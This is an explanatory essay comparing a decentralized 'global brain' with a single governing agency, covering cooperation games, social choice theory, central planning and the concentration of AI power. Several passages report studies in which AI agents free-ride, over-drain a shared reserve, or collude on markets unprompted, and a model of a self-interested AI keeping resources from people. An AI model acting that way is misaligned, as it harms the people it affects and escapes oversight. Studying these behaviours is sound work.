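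Agreeing on a standard is harder when each side prefers its own. Suppose each of two countries gains 3 if both use its standard, 2 if both use the other's, and nothing if they use different ones. Once they share a standard, neither gains by switching alone, but until then each may hold out, hoping the other will give in first. Heylighen expected this kind of resistance because changing an established rule is costly and governments lose some of their freedom to set rules. His example was countries that had refused to adopt the euro.

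### When cheating pays

An agreement is harder to keep when a party can gain by breaking it. Heylighen (1992), in *Evolution, Selfishness and Cooperation*, illustrated this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. For example, each player might get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector would get 5 and the cooperator nothing.

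In a population where a share *p* cooperates and people meet at random, a cooperator earns 3p on average, and a defector earns 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p. The defector therefore earns 1 + p more, whatever *p* is.

| Share cooperating | Cooperator earns | Defector earns | Defector earns after a fine of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 60% | 1.8 | 3.4 | 0.9 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 1.8 | −0.7 |
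| Nearly 0% | 0 | 1 | −1.5 |

A 60 percent majority was enough to settle which side of the road everyone drives on, but here a majority of cooperators gives defectors more people to exploit. If people imitate whoever earns more, cooperation dies out, and everyone ends up with 1 instead of 3. If defectors are fined more than 2, cooperation spreads to everyone instead. A smaller fine produces partial cooperation at most. With a fine of 1.5, for example, cooperators earn more than defectors only while fewer than half the population cooperates, so the population settles at an even split.

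But somebody must levy the fine, and they usually lose time, money or a friend by doing so. Suppose a cooperator loses 1 each time they fine a defector. When half the population defects, a cooperator who fines every defector they meet earns on average 0.5 less per meeting than one who never does. This creates the second-order free-rider problem, in which cooperators who never punish benefit from the order that others maintain, so they do better and spread. If only 70 percent of the people a defector meets levy a fine of 2.5, the average fine falls to 1.75, and defectors again earn more than cooperators once more than three-quarters of the population cooperates. The group could also fine those who fail to punish, but then someone would have to bear the loss from levying those fines.

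The problem is hardest to solve at the start and becomes less severe once cooperation is common. If only 2 percent of people defect, punishing every defector lowers the punisher's payoff by an average of just 0.02 per meeting, and a little social pressure might be enough to make people accept that loss.

People punish cheats even when doing so leaves them worse off. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) cites human experiments in which punishment by peers reduced what people took from a shared resource by 30 to 60 percent. One of the games it sets for AI agents shows the incentive that punishment has to overcome. Ten players share a pool of 100 units, and each may take up to 10. Whatever is left triples in value and is divided equally among all the players. If nobody takes anything, each player gets 30, and if everyone takes 10,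 each gets only 10. Yet a player gains a net 0.7 for each unit taken, because a unit left in the pool returns only 0.3 to that player.

AI agents vary widely in how they deal with free riders. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) let agents from seven families of models choose between two institutions, only one of which allowed members to spend their own resources to punish or reward others. Some models moved almost unanimously to that institution and reached high levels of cooperation. In other populations, cooperation rose and fell or collapsed, and some agents kept to a fixed strategy whatever the others did. Models built to reason at length before answering tended to become free riders, so making the parts of a system more intelligent does not necessarily make the system more cooperative.

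### Four identical agents and a shared battery

A shared resource can fail even when all its users have the same goal. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) placed four copies of one AI model in a simulated energy community. Each agent had spare electricity by day and needed more at night. It could store energy privately, give some to a shared reserve, reduce its demand or draw on the reserve. It was told to keep its own service running, but was not told to protect the reserve. The agents could not communicate, trade or see what the others had given or taken.

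The reserve refilled like a stock of fish, which grows slowly when there are few fish to breed or when the sea is nearly full, and fastest in between. In the standard formula, a stock that can grow to 100 and adds 10 a year at a level of 50 adds only 6.4 at a level of 20. If users push the stock below the midpoint, it therefore regrows less each time, even if they take no more than before.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues varied how fast the reserve could refill and tested small or mid-sized models from the GPT, Gemini and Grok families. All three preserved the reserve when the group's demand did not exceed the maximum refill rate, but took too much when demand exceeded it by 10 or 20 percent. At 20 percent, requests over the first 12 rounds averaged 1.21 times the maximum refill rate, and the reserve fell below its most productive level between rounds 5 and 7. The same agents then received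 poorer service.

In this case, patience alone could have prevented the failure, without a fine or a ruler. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what a planner would do for the whole group, and what four selfish but farsighted users would do. In both calculations, the reserve survived when each round of delay made service count for 5 percent less, so that service ten rounds later was worth about 60 percent as much as service now. The agents behaved like users who cared much less about the future.

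The experiment is a hard test for self-organization because the agents had none of the signals that a global brain would supply. A price that rose as the reserve fell, or a public record of what each agent had taken, might have changed the outcome. But the agents were also copies of one model with identical instructions, an advantage that actors in the real world lack. In GovSim, an earlier test that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues discuss, most groups of AI agents also failed to preserve a renewable resource.

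*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts such failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Drivers miscoordinate when they choose different sides of the road, even though they would all prefer to agree. The prisoner's dilemma is a conflict because each player gains from a choice that harms the other. In collusion, agents cooperate successfully in ways that harm other people. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite experiments in which AI agents divided up a market or coordinated on collusive outcomes without being told to. Better cooperation among the parts of a global brain would therefore not always be good for the rest of the world.

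### Conflicts that no fine dissolves

A fine raises the cost of an action but doesn't change people's goals. Suppose someone invents a cheap way to set the temperature of the whole planet. A cold northern country wants it one degree warmer, and an island country losing land to the sea wants it one degree cooler. Neither is cheating, but there can be only one setting. A fine could make one of them give way, but whoever set it would already have decided whose goal should prevail.

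The two countries might still make a deal. If the northern country would lose 10 billion dollars from cooling and the island would gain 30 billion, the island could pay it 20 billion, and both would be better off. This works only if the island has the money, each side believes the other will keep its word, and both are willing to put a price on what they want. People defending a holy site or their own survival may refuse any price.

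Self-organization can also deal with different goals by letting people pursue them separately. One town can ban cars while the next builds a motorway, and people can move to whichever they prefer. Heylighen's case for diversity is strongest for choices like these. In the assembler case, however, a laboratory that released self-copying machines would be choosing for everybody. The same is true of any action that has one outcome for the whole planet, and such actions may become more common as technology grows more powerful.

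### Norms that need an enemy

Heylighen had earlier given a less hopeful account of how cooperation arises. He and Campbell argued that evolution selects individuals and groups at the same time, often in opposite directions. For example, in a prisoner's dilemma where 80 percent of a group cooperate, cooperators earn 2.4 and defectors earn 4.2, so defectors spread within the group. But the group's members earn 2.76 on average, compared with 1.56 in a group where only 20 percent cooperate, so the more cooperative group may replace the less cooperative one.

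The outcome depends on the relative strength and speed of the two effects. Heylighen and Campbell expected selection among individuals to be faster than selection among groups, because a group has far more possible arrangements to try before it finds a good one. *Williams Rule and Its Relevance for Positive Change Efforts* sets out the corresponding biological principle that a group can evolve to function well as a unit only if selection between groups is strong enough to counteract disruptive selection within them.

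The history of life suggests that this is difficult. Heylighen and Campbell cited the biologist Leo Buss, who counted 23 main groups of simple organisms, 17 of which have many-celled members. Only three lines (plants, fungi and animals) developed specialized cells in more than a handful of species. Ants and bees largely avoid the problem because most workers do not reproduce, so a selfish worker has little chance of passing on her selfishness. People have their own children and interests, so Heylighen and Campbell rejected Turchin's view of society as a superorganism, which they thought ignored how people who cooperate still compete.

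Heylighen and Campbell explained large-scale human cooperation by conformity. People tend to adopt the beliefs of the majority around them, so members of a small group become more alike, while separate groups become more different from each other. If one group happens to adopt a norm of helping others, conformity protects the norm from free riders, and the group may outcompete its neighbors. Conformity can also help with the second-order problem, since people can copy the habit of punishing cheats as easily as any other. They thought that humans probably have an inborn fear of being shut out by their group, which makes even a punishment that takes little effort effective.

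Norms that win in competition between groups tend to favor insiders. Heylighen and Campbell called the result "clique selfishness", in which members help one another at the expense of everyone else. An outside threat strengthens this loyalty, and insecure leaders can exploit it. Clique selfishness also occurs on a smaller scale in workplaces, where colleagues may cover for one another's poor work and think they are being decent.

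This is a serious difficulty for a global brain. Competition between groups can select for norms that make a village or a nation cooperate, but humanity as a whole has no rival. Heylighen and Campbell therefore doubted Turchin's expectation that nations would inevitably join under a world government. They hoped that computer networks might spread helpful beliefs around the globe, but predicted major conflicts along the way. By 2007, Heylighen was far more optimistic. He still considered conformity the most compelling explanation for how human cooperation began. But he thought that once people specialized, society would evolve mainly through its parts adapting to one another, and would not need selection by rival groups or anything else outside it. Such adaptation gives a firm a reason to satisfy its customers, but no reason to limit pollution that harms people living near its factory.

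Heylighen and Campbell also did not expect norms to be enough. They thought a complex society needed at least four kinds of control, each making up for weaknesses in the others. People can watch one another, but only in small groups. Religious or moral beliefs can restrain people when nobody is watching, but beliefs diverge as a society grows. Laws can cover millions of strangers, but no country can afford a police officer for every citizen. Markets match supply to demand without central control, but they depend on the other controls to stop people from cheating. Only law resembles control by a separate authority, and even Heylighen and Campbell did not think society could do without it.

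### Stewart's manager

John Stewart, who worked with Heylighen's research group in Brussels, proposed a way for a society to make selfish behavior serve the common good. In *Evolutionary Possibilities*, Stewart (2017) called it "consequence-capture", which means that everyone receives enough of the benefits and harms that their actions cause for the whole. A factory that had to pay for all the damage from its smoke would install filters even if its owner cared nothing about clean air.

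Simple exchanges of favors only partly achieve this, because free riders can take without giving. Stewart therefore added a "manager" with the power to restrain a group's members and redistribute what they produce. He suggested that the first managers were probably plunderers who then found that they could gain more by taking a steady share than by taking everything once. This gave them a reason to make the group more productive, and therefore to suppress cheats.

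Suppose a manager takes a fifth of everything a group earns in the prisoner's dilemma above. If everyone defects, the members earn 1 each and the manager gets 0.2 per member. If everyone cooperates, they earn 3 each and the manager gets 0.6. Even a completely selfish manager would therefore spend up to 0.4 per member to make them cooperate. This solves the second-order free-rider problem, because the party that pays for enforcement also collects part of the gain.

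It also seems to bring back the controller that a global brain is supposed to lack. Stewart still called such a society self-organizing, because people in it pursue their own interests and nobody plans the details. Heylighen's definition of a global brain is stricter, since it rules out any controller. If a manager could restrain everyone on Earth and nobody could restrain it, it would be a singleton.

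Stewart allowed for another kind of manager, which might fit the definition. It consists of norms or inherited tendencies that all members of a group carry, as in early human tribes. These lead people to reward those who contribute and to punish or exclude those who don't, so the group has no ruler. But Stewart thought that people managed this way are just as constrained as people under a ruler and can be less free to innovate, because the group tends to treat anyone who departs from its norms as a cheat. That would undermine Heylighen's argument that a global brain needs people who think differently. Stewart also doubted that shared norms alone could hold a large, mixed society together, and thought this was partly why rulers took over as societies grew.

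Some evidence suggests that central roles emerge even when nobody imposes them. Heylighen and Campbell described laboratory experiments in which five people each held a few playing cards and had to find the best poker hand among them. Groups that passed all their messages through one person did best, even when that person was the least able of the five. Groups whose members could all write to one another came second, and with practice they drifted toward using a central person too. The players all wanted the same thing, so the experiments show that it helps to have one person gather and pass on information, but not that a group needs someone in charge. Heylighen and Campbell nevertheless expected people in central positions to use them for their own benefit.

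The remaining problem is how to keep the manager honest. In Stewart's theory, competition does this for most of evolution, because a group whose manager takes too much loses to better-run groups. He noted that there are fewer than 200 sovereign countries, too few for strong competition, and that a single planetary society would have no competitors at all. He wanted rules that hold the people who govern to account, rather than a return to smaller societies. Magna Carta and elections were early examples of such rules. Each level of management would answer to another, with the constitution at the top. He admitted that elections are a weak constraint so far, because voters can only choose between a handful of policy packages every few years.

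Ronfeldt found Stewart's emphasis on layers of management uncomfortably close to totalitarian thinking. He also rejected Stewart's claim, in a later paper, that there can be only one global organization at a time, because he thought several were already competing. He expected perhaps five to ten enormous AI-powered entities to emerge and coexist rather than merge. If so, rivals could punish each entity for managing badly, but no manager would handle the conflicts between them.

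## Conflicting goals under a single agency

A singleton would be the manager that Ronfeldt's rival entities lack. It could make rules that bind all of them, punish violations, and raise taxes to pay for the punishment.

In the earlier example, two rival powers have 100 missiles each. In a network, either can propose a limit, but a power that keeps to it while the other cheats ends up weaker, so both keep building. A singleton can set the limit at 100 each, inspect both arsenals and destroy any missiles over the limit. Bostrom noted that arms races are expensive even when they never lead to war, so the limit also saves both sides money. He also thought that a singleton founded before anyone had a decisive technology could share the benefits more equally than one founded by the winner of the race for it.

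Part of the advantage comes from having a center. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) describes this advantage in firms. *n* members need n(n − 1) links to deal with each other directly, counting each direction separately, but only *n* links to deal through a headquarters. For 195 countries, that is 37,830 links versus 195. The center also has more leverage, because it can cut a member off from the whole network, while any other member can withhold only what it owns.

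The agency at the top can enforce a decision, but it must first turn many people's beliefs and goals into one policy.

### Three voters and a delay

Suppose a world council of three members must decide whether to delay a new AI system. They agree that they should delay it if and only if the system is dangerous and a delay is feasible.

| | This system is dangerous | A delay is feasible | So delay |
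|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member B | Yes | No | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, but the council accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The problem gets worse with more premises. With three premises and five equal blocs, three of the blocs might each reject a different premise. Every premise would then pass with 80 percent of the vote, though only 40 percent of voters accept all three.

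If the council votes only on the premises and lets the conclusion follow, it will delay the system against the wishes of two of its three members. If it votes only on the conclusion, it will go ahead, even though most members think the system is dangerous and most think a delay is feasible. The choice of procedure therefore determines the outcome. Voting on the premises also rewards dishonesty, since Member B can prevent a delay by claiming to think the system is safe.

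If the three members were laboratories in a network with no controller, they could not contradict themselves in this way, because they would have no joint position. Laboratory A would wait, and laboratories B and C would switch the system on.

### Arrow's theorem

The three blocs that ranked safety, freedom and wealth in different orders had a similar problem, since a majority preferred some other value to whichever came first. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that a cleverer voting rule would not remove it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains, he looked for a method that turns people's rankings of some options into a single ranking for the group, and he set five conditions:

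- The method works for any combination of individual rankings.
- The group's ranking covers all the options and never goes in a circle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person always gets their way.

Arrow's theorem is that no method meets all five conditions when there are three or more options. Majority voting between pairs of options meets every condition except the second.

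The difficulty disappears when there are only two options, so a council might turn every issue into a series of yes-or-no votes. The order of the votes can then decide the result. If the three blocs first choose between safety and freedom, safety wins but then loses to wealth. If they start with freedom and wealth, freedom wins but then loses to safety.

A dictator meets all the conditions except the last, but putting one mind in charge would not necessarily avoid the problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theorem also applies to a single decision maker who has to combine several criteria. An AI that cared about safety, freedom and wealth, and knew only how the options ranked on each, would face the same choice as the three blocs. It could let one value always prevail, or it could give up another of Arrow's conditions.

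This problem may not arise if people's rankings are similar enough in shape. Suppose the three blocs disagree only about how long to delay the AI system. Their favorite delays are 0, 6 and 24 months, and each likes other lengths less the further they are from its favorite. Six months then beats both no delay and 24 months by two blocs to one. With preferences like these, the middle voter's favorite wins. Discussion may help people see an issue along a single line like this, and experiments that recorded people's preferences before and after deliberation are consistent with that. A global brain could help a singleton here because it would be good at spreading discussion.

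Another option is to relax the standard of consistency a little, but this helps very little. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1969 that, if the other conditions hold, some set of "oligarchs" will decide whenever they all agree, and each of them can block the group from preferring an option that he or she opposes. If everyone is an oligarch, everyone has a veto, which leads to the same problem with holdouts as in the assembler case.

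According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, some followers of the political scientist William Riker conclude that government by the will of the people is an incoherent illusion. Others think some of Arrow's conditions are unreasonable and that the prospects are much better without them. People can govern a singleton despite the theorem, but the question of what humanity wants may have no answer until somebody chooses a method for answering it.

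### Harsanyi's sum

Arrow used only rankings, which don't measure how strongly people feel. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi measured this through people's attitudes to gambles. If someone considers an outcome exactly as good as a 60 percent chance of their best outcome and a 40 percent chance of their worst, that outcome gets 0.6 on a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Economists call these numbers utilities, and in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, Pivato defines them through such lotteries.

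Under Harsanyi's theorem, a group must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of its members' utilities if three premises hold: each member chooses consistently among gambles, the group does too, and the group prefers whatever all its members prefer. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies this to the goals of a single powerful AI. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is the proposal that such an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought about it longer. The post argues that adding a separate term for equality requires giving up one of the premises, and that it would be better to leave the term out.

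But the theorem does not fix the weights. Suppose group A values policy X at 10 and policy Y at 0, while group B values X at 0 and Y at 6.

| How the groups' scales compare | Total for X | Total for Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 10 | 6 | X |
| B's numbers doubled | 10 | 12 | Y |
| Each group's best policy set to 1 | 1 | 1 | Tie |

Doubling B's numbers doesn't change which choices B would make or which gambles B would accept, so observing people's choices can't show which row of the table is right. Y wins if one point on B's scale counts for more than 1.67 points on A's, and somebody has to decide whether it does.

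According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if some voters have more at stake than others, total utility is greatest when each vote counts in proportion to the voter's stake. This doesn't solve the problem here, because A's stake is 10 but the groups disagree about whether B's is 6 or 12. If votes depended on reported stakes, both groups would also have a reason to exaggerate.

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark argued that Harsanyi had shown no connection between these utilities and well-being, so a larger sum need not mean that people's lives go better. Greaves (2016) defends him against this criticism in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*. Another worry is fairness. In the tied case, tossing a coin between X and Y gives an expected total of 1, the same as choosing either policy outright, so the sum gives no reason to toss the coin.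 Yet many people would think a coin toss is the only fair way to decide.

### Who loses under each arrangement

People who cannot agree on how to weight conflicting goals might still agree on a procedure for choosing between them. Bostrom suggested that a singleton's inhabitants or their elected representatives could decide its goals. But future generations would have no vote, and a permanent minority could lose every time. If 60 percent of people want one thing and 40 percent another on each of ten issues, the majority can win all ten. A rule that gave extra weight to those who had lost before could let the minority win four, but winning four votes on road signs would not make up for losing one on war.

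A singleton could instead decide as little as possible. Bostrom's almost invisible AI would guarantee security and leave people free in most other matters. This protects minorities from the majority, but it doesn't protect people from neighbors, employers or families who do something the enforcer ignores. Somebody also has to define security. And the enforcer can't leave everything divisive to individual choice. If the cold country and the island can both alter the planet's temperature, an enforcer that does nothing lets whichever acts first, or most forcefully, get its way.

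Protected regions would let people with different values make different rules. Bostrom proposed keeping a variety of societies within a singleton mainly as insurance against the whole singleton going wrong, but this variety would also leave fewer questions that need a single answer. Dissenters inside each region would lose out. A right to leave would help them only if another region had to let them in and they could afford to go. People who think a practice is wrong everywhere would also lose out, because they would have to tolerate it in other regions.

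Bargaining offers a way around the problem of scales. A rule devised by the mathematician John Nash picks the outcome that makes the product of the parties' gains as large as possible, with each gain measured from what the party would get if there were no deal. Suppose groups A and B can agree to adopt policy X with probability *p* and policy Y otherwise, and both get 0 without a deal. The product is

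10p × 6(1 − p),

which is largest when *p* is one half. Doubling B's numbers doubles the product for every *p*, so the best *p* stays the same.

However, the result depends on how well each party would do without a deal. If A would get 4 without one, its gain is only 10p − 4, and the best *p* rises to 0.7. Such a rule would favor a state with a large army or a secure food supply over those who most need an agreement. A founder could measure gains from a fairer starting point than the real one, but the parties would then have to agree on that starting point.

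In a moral parliament, delegates represent moral views instead of places. Each view gets seats according to how many people hold it, or how plausible it seems, and the delegates trade votes. Pacifists with 5 percent of the seats might win a ban on one kind of weapon by supporting other delegates on taxes. This system helps people who care much more about some issues than others. It gives little to people whose principles forbid compromise, and nothing to those whose view has too small a share to win a seat.

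### The planner and the shoes

The agency also has to know enough to decide well. In the 1930s the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planning board with enough information could run an economy efficiently. Friedrich Hayek replied in his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that no board could have that information. Much of it is known to people on the spot, such as a shipper who knows which journeys will be half empty. It changes quickly, and some of it is hard to put into words.

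Turchin, a Soviet dissident as well as a cybernetician, explained the failure of Soviet planning in similar terms. According to Heylighen, he thought it lacked feedback, the most important part of cybernetic control. The planners issued commands with little regard for the results and could not work out how many shoes the population needed. With a gain close to zero, as here, the town in the earlier bread example could be 60 loaves short every day and no baker would have a reason to bake more.

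If the trouble was a lack of feedback, computers might have supplied it. According to the magazine Reason, Soviet researchers proposed a national network that would link all enterprises and process economic information in real time. In October 1962 Arthur Schlesinger, an assistant to President Kennedy, warned that it might give the Soviets "a tremendous advantage" by 1970. The Soviets never completed the network. Monthly Review's *Some Lessons on Planning for the Twenty-First Century* (2022) shares Turchin's diagnosis but draws the opposite lesson, that an automated model could now coordinate every industry.

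Understanding Society's *Dysfunctions of Soviet economic ministries* (2022) discusses research by the historians Paul Gregory and Andrei Markevich, who found that Stalin's economic agencies had many of the failings of other large organizations, such as poor communication, departments with conflicting priorities, and subordinates who pursue their own interests. A computer would not have fixed these problems. For example, if a factory can make 120 pairs of shoes a day, and next year's target depends on this year's report, its manager has a good reason to report 100.

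Computing a plan is a different problem from learning what to put into it. Suppose an economy has a million products, and a planner wants to know how much of each to make, given what goes into each one and what people finally want. The planner must solve a million equations with a million unknowns, which takes about 7 × 10¹⁷ steps by the standard method. A supercomputer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second could in principle finish in about a second. But if the planner has the wrong figure for how many shoes people want, the plan will call for the wrong number of shoes, even if the calculation is exact.

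### What advanced AI changes

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig make the best recent case that AI weakens Hayek's argument on both counts. AI can take in far more information than a human manager and turn local know-how into data that headquarters can copy. Hayek's shopkeeper knew which customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart can now use computers to learn this from sales records.

Their model has a headquarters and *N* local managers. The number *λ* is how many times more a manager's extra effort is worth when the headquarters coordinates that manager's assets with the others. The number *α* is the share of the uncoordinated value that the manager could produce alone, and *K* is how many managers' assets the headquarters can keep track of. If knowledge cannot leave the managers' heads, they should own the assets. If it can, and the managers are all alike, central ownership is sure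 to produce more when

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 managers and an *α* of 0.2, the threshold falls quickly as the headquarters becomes able to handle more.

| Managers' assets the headquarters can handle (K) | Coordination must multiply the value of effort by more than |
|---|---|
| 10 | 12.0 |
| 50 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 1.2 |

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite the chain Mrs. Fields Cookies in support. In the 1980s its central computer system sent each store instructions on when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. One of the chain's founders said that the company had taken decisions away from the stores, and that a manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan".

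The economist Goldfarb replies in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that knowledge can travel the other way. In a franchise, a manual often already covers the local routines, while headquarters staff have the harder skills, such as marketing and managing supplies. If AI makes those skills available to everyone, the owner of one restaurant may no longer need the chain. He cites an experiment in which individuals with AI did as well as teams without it. He concedes that his argument depends on many people having access to powerful AI, which depends on competition and regulation. He also doubts that a model of firms can support sweeping conclusions about command economies.

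That last doubt matters most for a singleton. Mrs. Fields and Walmart plan inside a market. They buy flour and trucks at prices set by other people's choices, and if they misjudge what customers want, the customers go elsewhere. A planner for the whole world would have no outside prices to consult and no competitor to lose customers to. The success of large firms shows that central planning can work with that kind of feedback, which Turchin found missing in the Soviet Union.

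It is also unclear how much of what people want exists as data. Acemoglu (2023) raised this question in an article that Khaleej Times also published as *Would AI-enabled communism work?* The article quotes Hayek's remark that the knowledge he had in mind "cannot enter into statistics", which implies that even an all-powerful language model could not handle it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that machines may never learn people's preferences perfectly, especially unusual ones, but they expect these gaps to shrink.

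Closing one of these gaps takes more than a better model. Knowledge Problem's *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems* describes market outcomes as the result of people making choices and acting on them. Someone may not know whether a quieter apartment is worth another 200 dollars a month until they have to pay for it. An AI that predicts such choices learns from earlier ones, and if it starts to allocate the apartments itself, people stop making the choices it needs to learn from. So advanced AI may remove the difficulty of computing a plan, and much of the difficulty of collecting facts, but to find out what people want it would still have to let them choose.

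A singleton could leave most things alone, since Bostrom's definition doesn't require it to plan the economy. An agency that only banned certain weapons would need to know about weapons but not about consumer goods such as shoes. So the knowledge problem, though a strong argument against a singleton that manages everything, is a weak one against a singleton this limited.

### Intelligence without fixed goals

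Arrow, Harsanyi and the planners all start with people who already know what they want. Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), who worked at the Global Brain Institute, question that starting point in *Open Ended Intelligence*. They criticize a common definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which requires someone to supply the goals first. They argue that intelligence begins earlier, when a system works out which problems to solve and even where it ends and its surroundings begin.

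They also argue that no goal can cover all the others, because advancing one part of it would set back another. In their alternative, "open-ended intelligence", many different agents affect one another until they form a coordinated whole. The whole is most intelligent when its parts work together but remain distinct, because parts that ignore one another don't form a system, and if they all behave alike, most of them are redundant.

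On this view, values are products of the process, and they often conflict at first. Weinbaum and Veitas give the example of a large market where the same item sells at different prices in different places. As buyers and sellers learn of one another's deals, the prices converge. If values in general behave like this, a singleton that adds up everyone's present goals is measuring values that are still forming. In a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) quotes Weinbaum as comparing humanity to an embryo. Weinbaum thought there was no single answer to what such an embryo should do, beyond keeping the process going, and that people might not agree even on that.

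But prices converge because traders can profit by buying an item where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive, and differences between religions offer no similar profit. Weinbaum and Veitas describe another mechanism, in which links between compatible agents grow stronger and links between incompatible ones fade, as when people in a mixed crowd drift toward those who speak their language. This reduces friction by separating people who disagree, so it would not help the cold country and the island, which share a planet however little they interact.

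Weinbaum and Goertzel also use the idea against Bostrom's view that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal. Weinbaum holds that ability and goals develop together and shape each other. Goertzel therefore thinks it very unlikely that a superintelligence would devote itself to something as stupid as turning the universe into paperclips, Bostrom's example. He expects advanced AIs to revise their goals as they learn, much as children come to care about different things as they grow up. He admits that his optimism about building such AIs rests on intuition and that he cannot prove it.

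Even if this view of intelligence is right, it would not rule out a singleton. An agency can change its goals and stay supreme, just as a parliament can reverse its policies after every election and remain sovereign. An AI that revised its goals every week could stay supreme if its goals were clear enough to act on that week and it had enough power to stop anyone who objected. In one respect, people would have more to fear under such an AI than under one with fixed goals, because they could not tell what it would forbid next.

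## Whether either arrangement would last

A singleton could outlast its original values, since an AI could rule forever while revising its goals every week. A global brain could end less visibly, because the network might keep running after a company or government had gained control of it, even though it would no longer be organizing itself.

### Why large networks get larger

Many networks have increasing returns, meaning that they become more attractive as more people join. Suppose two messaging platforms have 55 and 45 percent of all users, and nobody ever leaves. If each newcomer joins the platform of a randomly chosen existing user, then on average 55 percent of newcomers join the larger platform and its share stays the same.

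Suppose instead that each newcomer asks two users, joins if both name the same platform, and otherwise asks another two. If the leader's share is *s*, both users name it with probability s² and both name its rival with probability (1 − s)². The leader's share of newcomers is therefore

s² / (s² + (1 − s)²),

which is about 60 percent when *s* is 55 percent. The leader pulls away, as the table shows for newcomers who go by the shares at the start of each doubling.

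| Times the number of users has doubled | Leader's share if newcomers copy one user | Leader's share if two users must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 55% |
| 1 | 55% | 57% |
| 3 | 55% | 66% |
| 5 | 55% | 80% |
| 10 | 55% | 99% |

The market can still become lopsided when each newcomer copies one user. If each platform starts with a single user, early luck matters so much that every final split is equally likely. But this doesn't lead to monopoly, as requiring two users to agree would.

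The formula is the same one used earlier for imaginary drivers who copied one another until nearly all kept to the right. Unlike a rule of the road, however, a platform usually has an owner. A global brain is therefore most likely to keep many centers where a platform's size does little to attract people, for example because they can use several platforms at once or send messages between them.

Increasing returns also make it hard to start an open alternative. In H+ Magazine, Goertzel gave the example of the Semantic Web, a plan to label web pages so computers could interpret them. The labels would be useful only if a large share of websites had them, so few site owners had a reason to add them first. Heylighen partly agreed, but also blamed the difficulty of agreeing on categories. Both problems could delay the open protocol that he expected to replace commercial platforms.

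### When dependence protects the weaker side

Heylighen expected mutual dependence to stop any organization from dominating the rest. His complaint about commercial secrecy points to a weakness in this argument. Google depends on its users as a group but hardly on any one user, and users can't see how it ranks what they read. If one user in a thousand leaves a social network, the company loses 0.1 percent of its audience, while each person who leaves may lose touch with everyone who stays.

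Principia Cybernetica's page *The superorganism* attributes totalitarian regimes to a person or group that wants to keep power and privileges at everyone else's expense. A company that hides its formulas to protect its profits has a milder version of that motive, and being part of a network does not remove it.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models how much the weaker side needs the stronger side to depend on it. In the model, people and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources, and the AI cares only about its own output. Let *θ* be the fraction of that output it could produce without people. The AI will give up at most 1 − *θ* of the resources, because if it gave up more, it would do better alone.

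Suppose AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, so that people need only a quarter of them to live as well as they did before AI. If the AI could produce half its output without people, it would give up as much as half the resources, and people could end up better off than before. If it could produce 90 percent without them, it would give up no more than a tenth. People might still accept that share, because a conflict could leave them with even less, but they would be worse off than if AI had never existed.

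People could also protect themselves by threatening to damage the AI's output. If the AI didn't need them at all, they would have to be able to destroy more than a quarter of it. A threat to destroy 30 units would work against an AI that produces 100, but not against one that produces 1,000.

Mohseni assumes that AI will need people less as it becomes more capable. That could be wrong if new jobs for people keep appearing. An AI that cared enough about people would treat them well even if it didn't need them, but versions that kept more for themselves would spread faster unless someone reliably punished those versions.

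If AI remains a tool, the stronger party in this model is whoever controls it, such as a company that needs its workers and customers less each year. Even if two parties depend on each other completely, power may not stay evenly divided between them. Most animal cells cannot live without mitochondria, the structures that supply their energy, and mitochondria cannot live outside cells. But as Mohseni notes, most mitochondrial genes moved to the cell's nucleus long ago, which put the host cell in control. If society resembles an organism, one part of it might likewise gain control over others that it depends on.

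### How concentrated AI is

A few companies already supply most of the AI that businesses use. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88 percent of businesses' use of language models through APIs, the connections that let a company's software call on a model. This is an oligopoly, so a customer who dislikes one supplier can switch to another, but a failure at one of them could disrupt many companies at once.

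The estimate measures use, which can change faster than control over research and computers. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, writes that seven large American technology companies and a handful of others control leading AI research. Banks, investors and government agencies support them, and the Chinese state is putting vast resources into its own AI. This is closer to a multipolar world than to a network in which every part has a say.

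New abilities do spread. *Mythos and AI-Enabled Coups* argues that rivals will soon match Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities, just as they have matched earlier advances. Open models, which anyone can download and run, should follow eventually. The two companies that released proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day also seem to have been close in ability.

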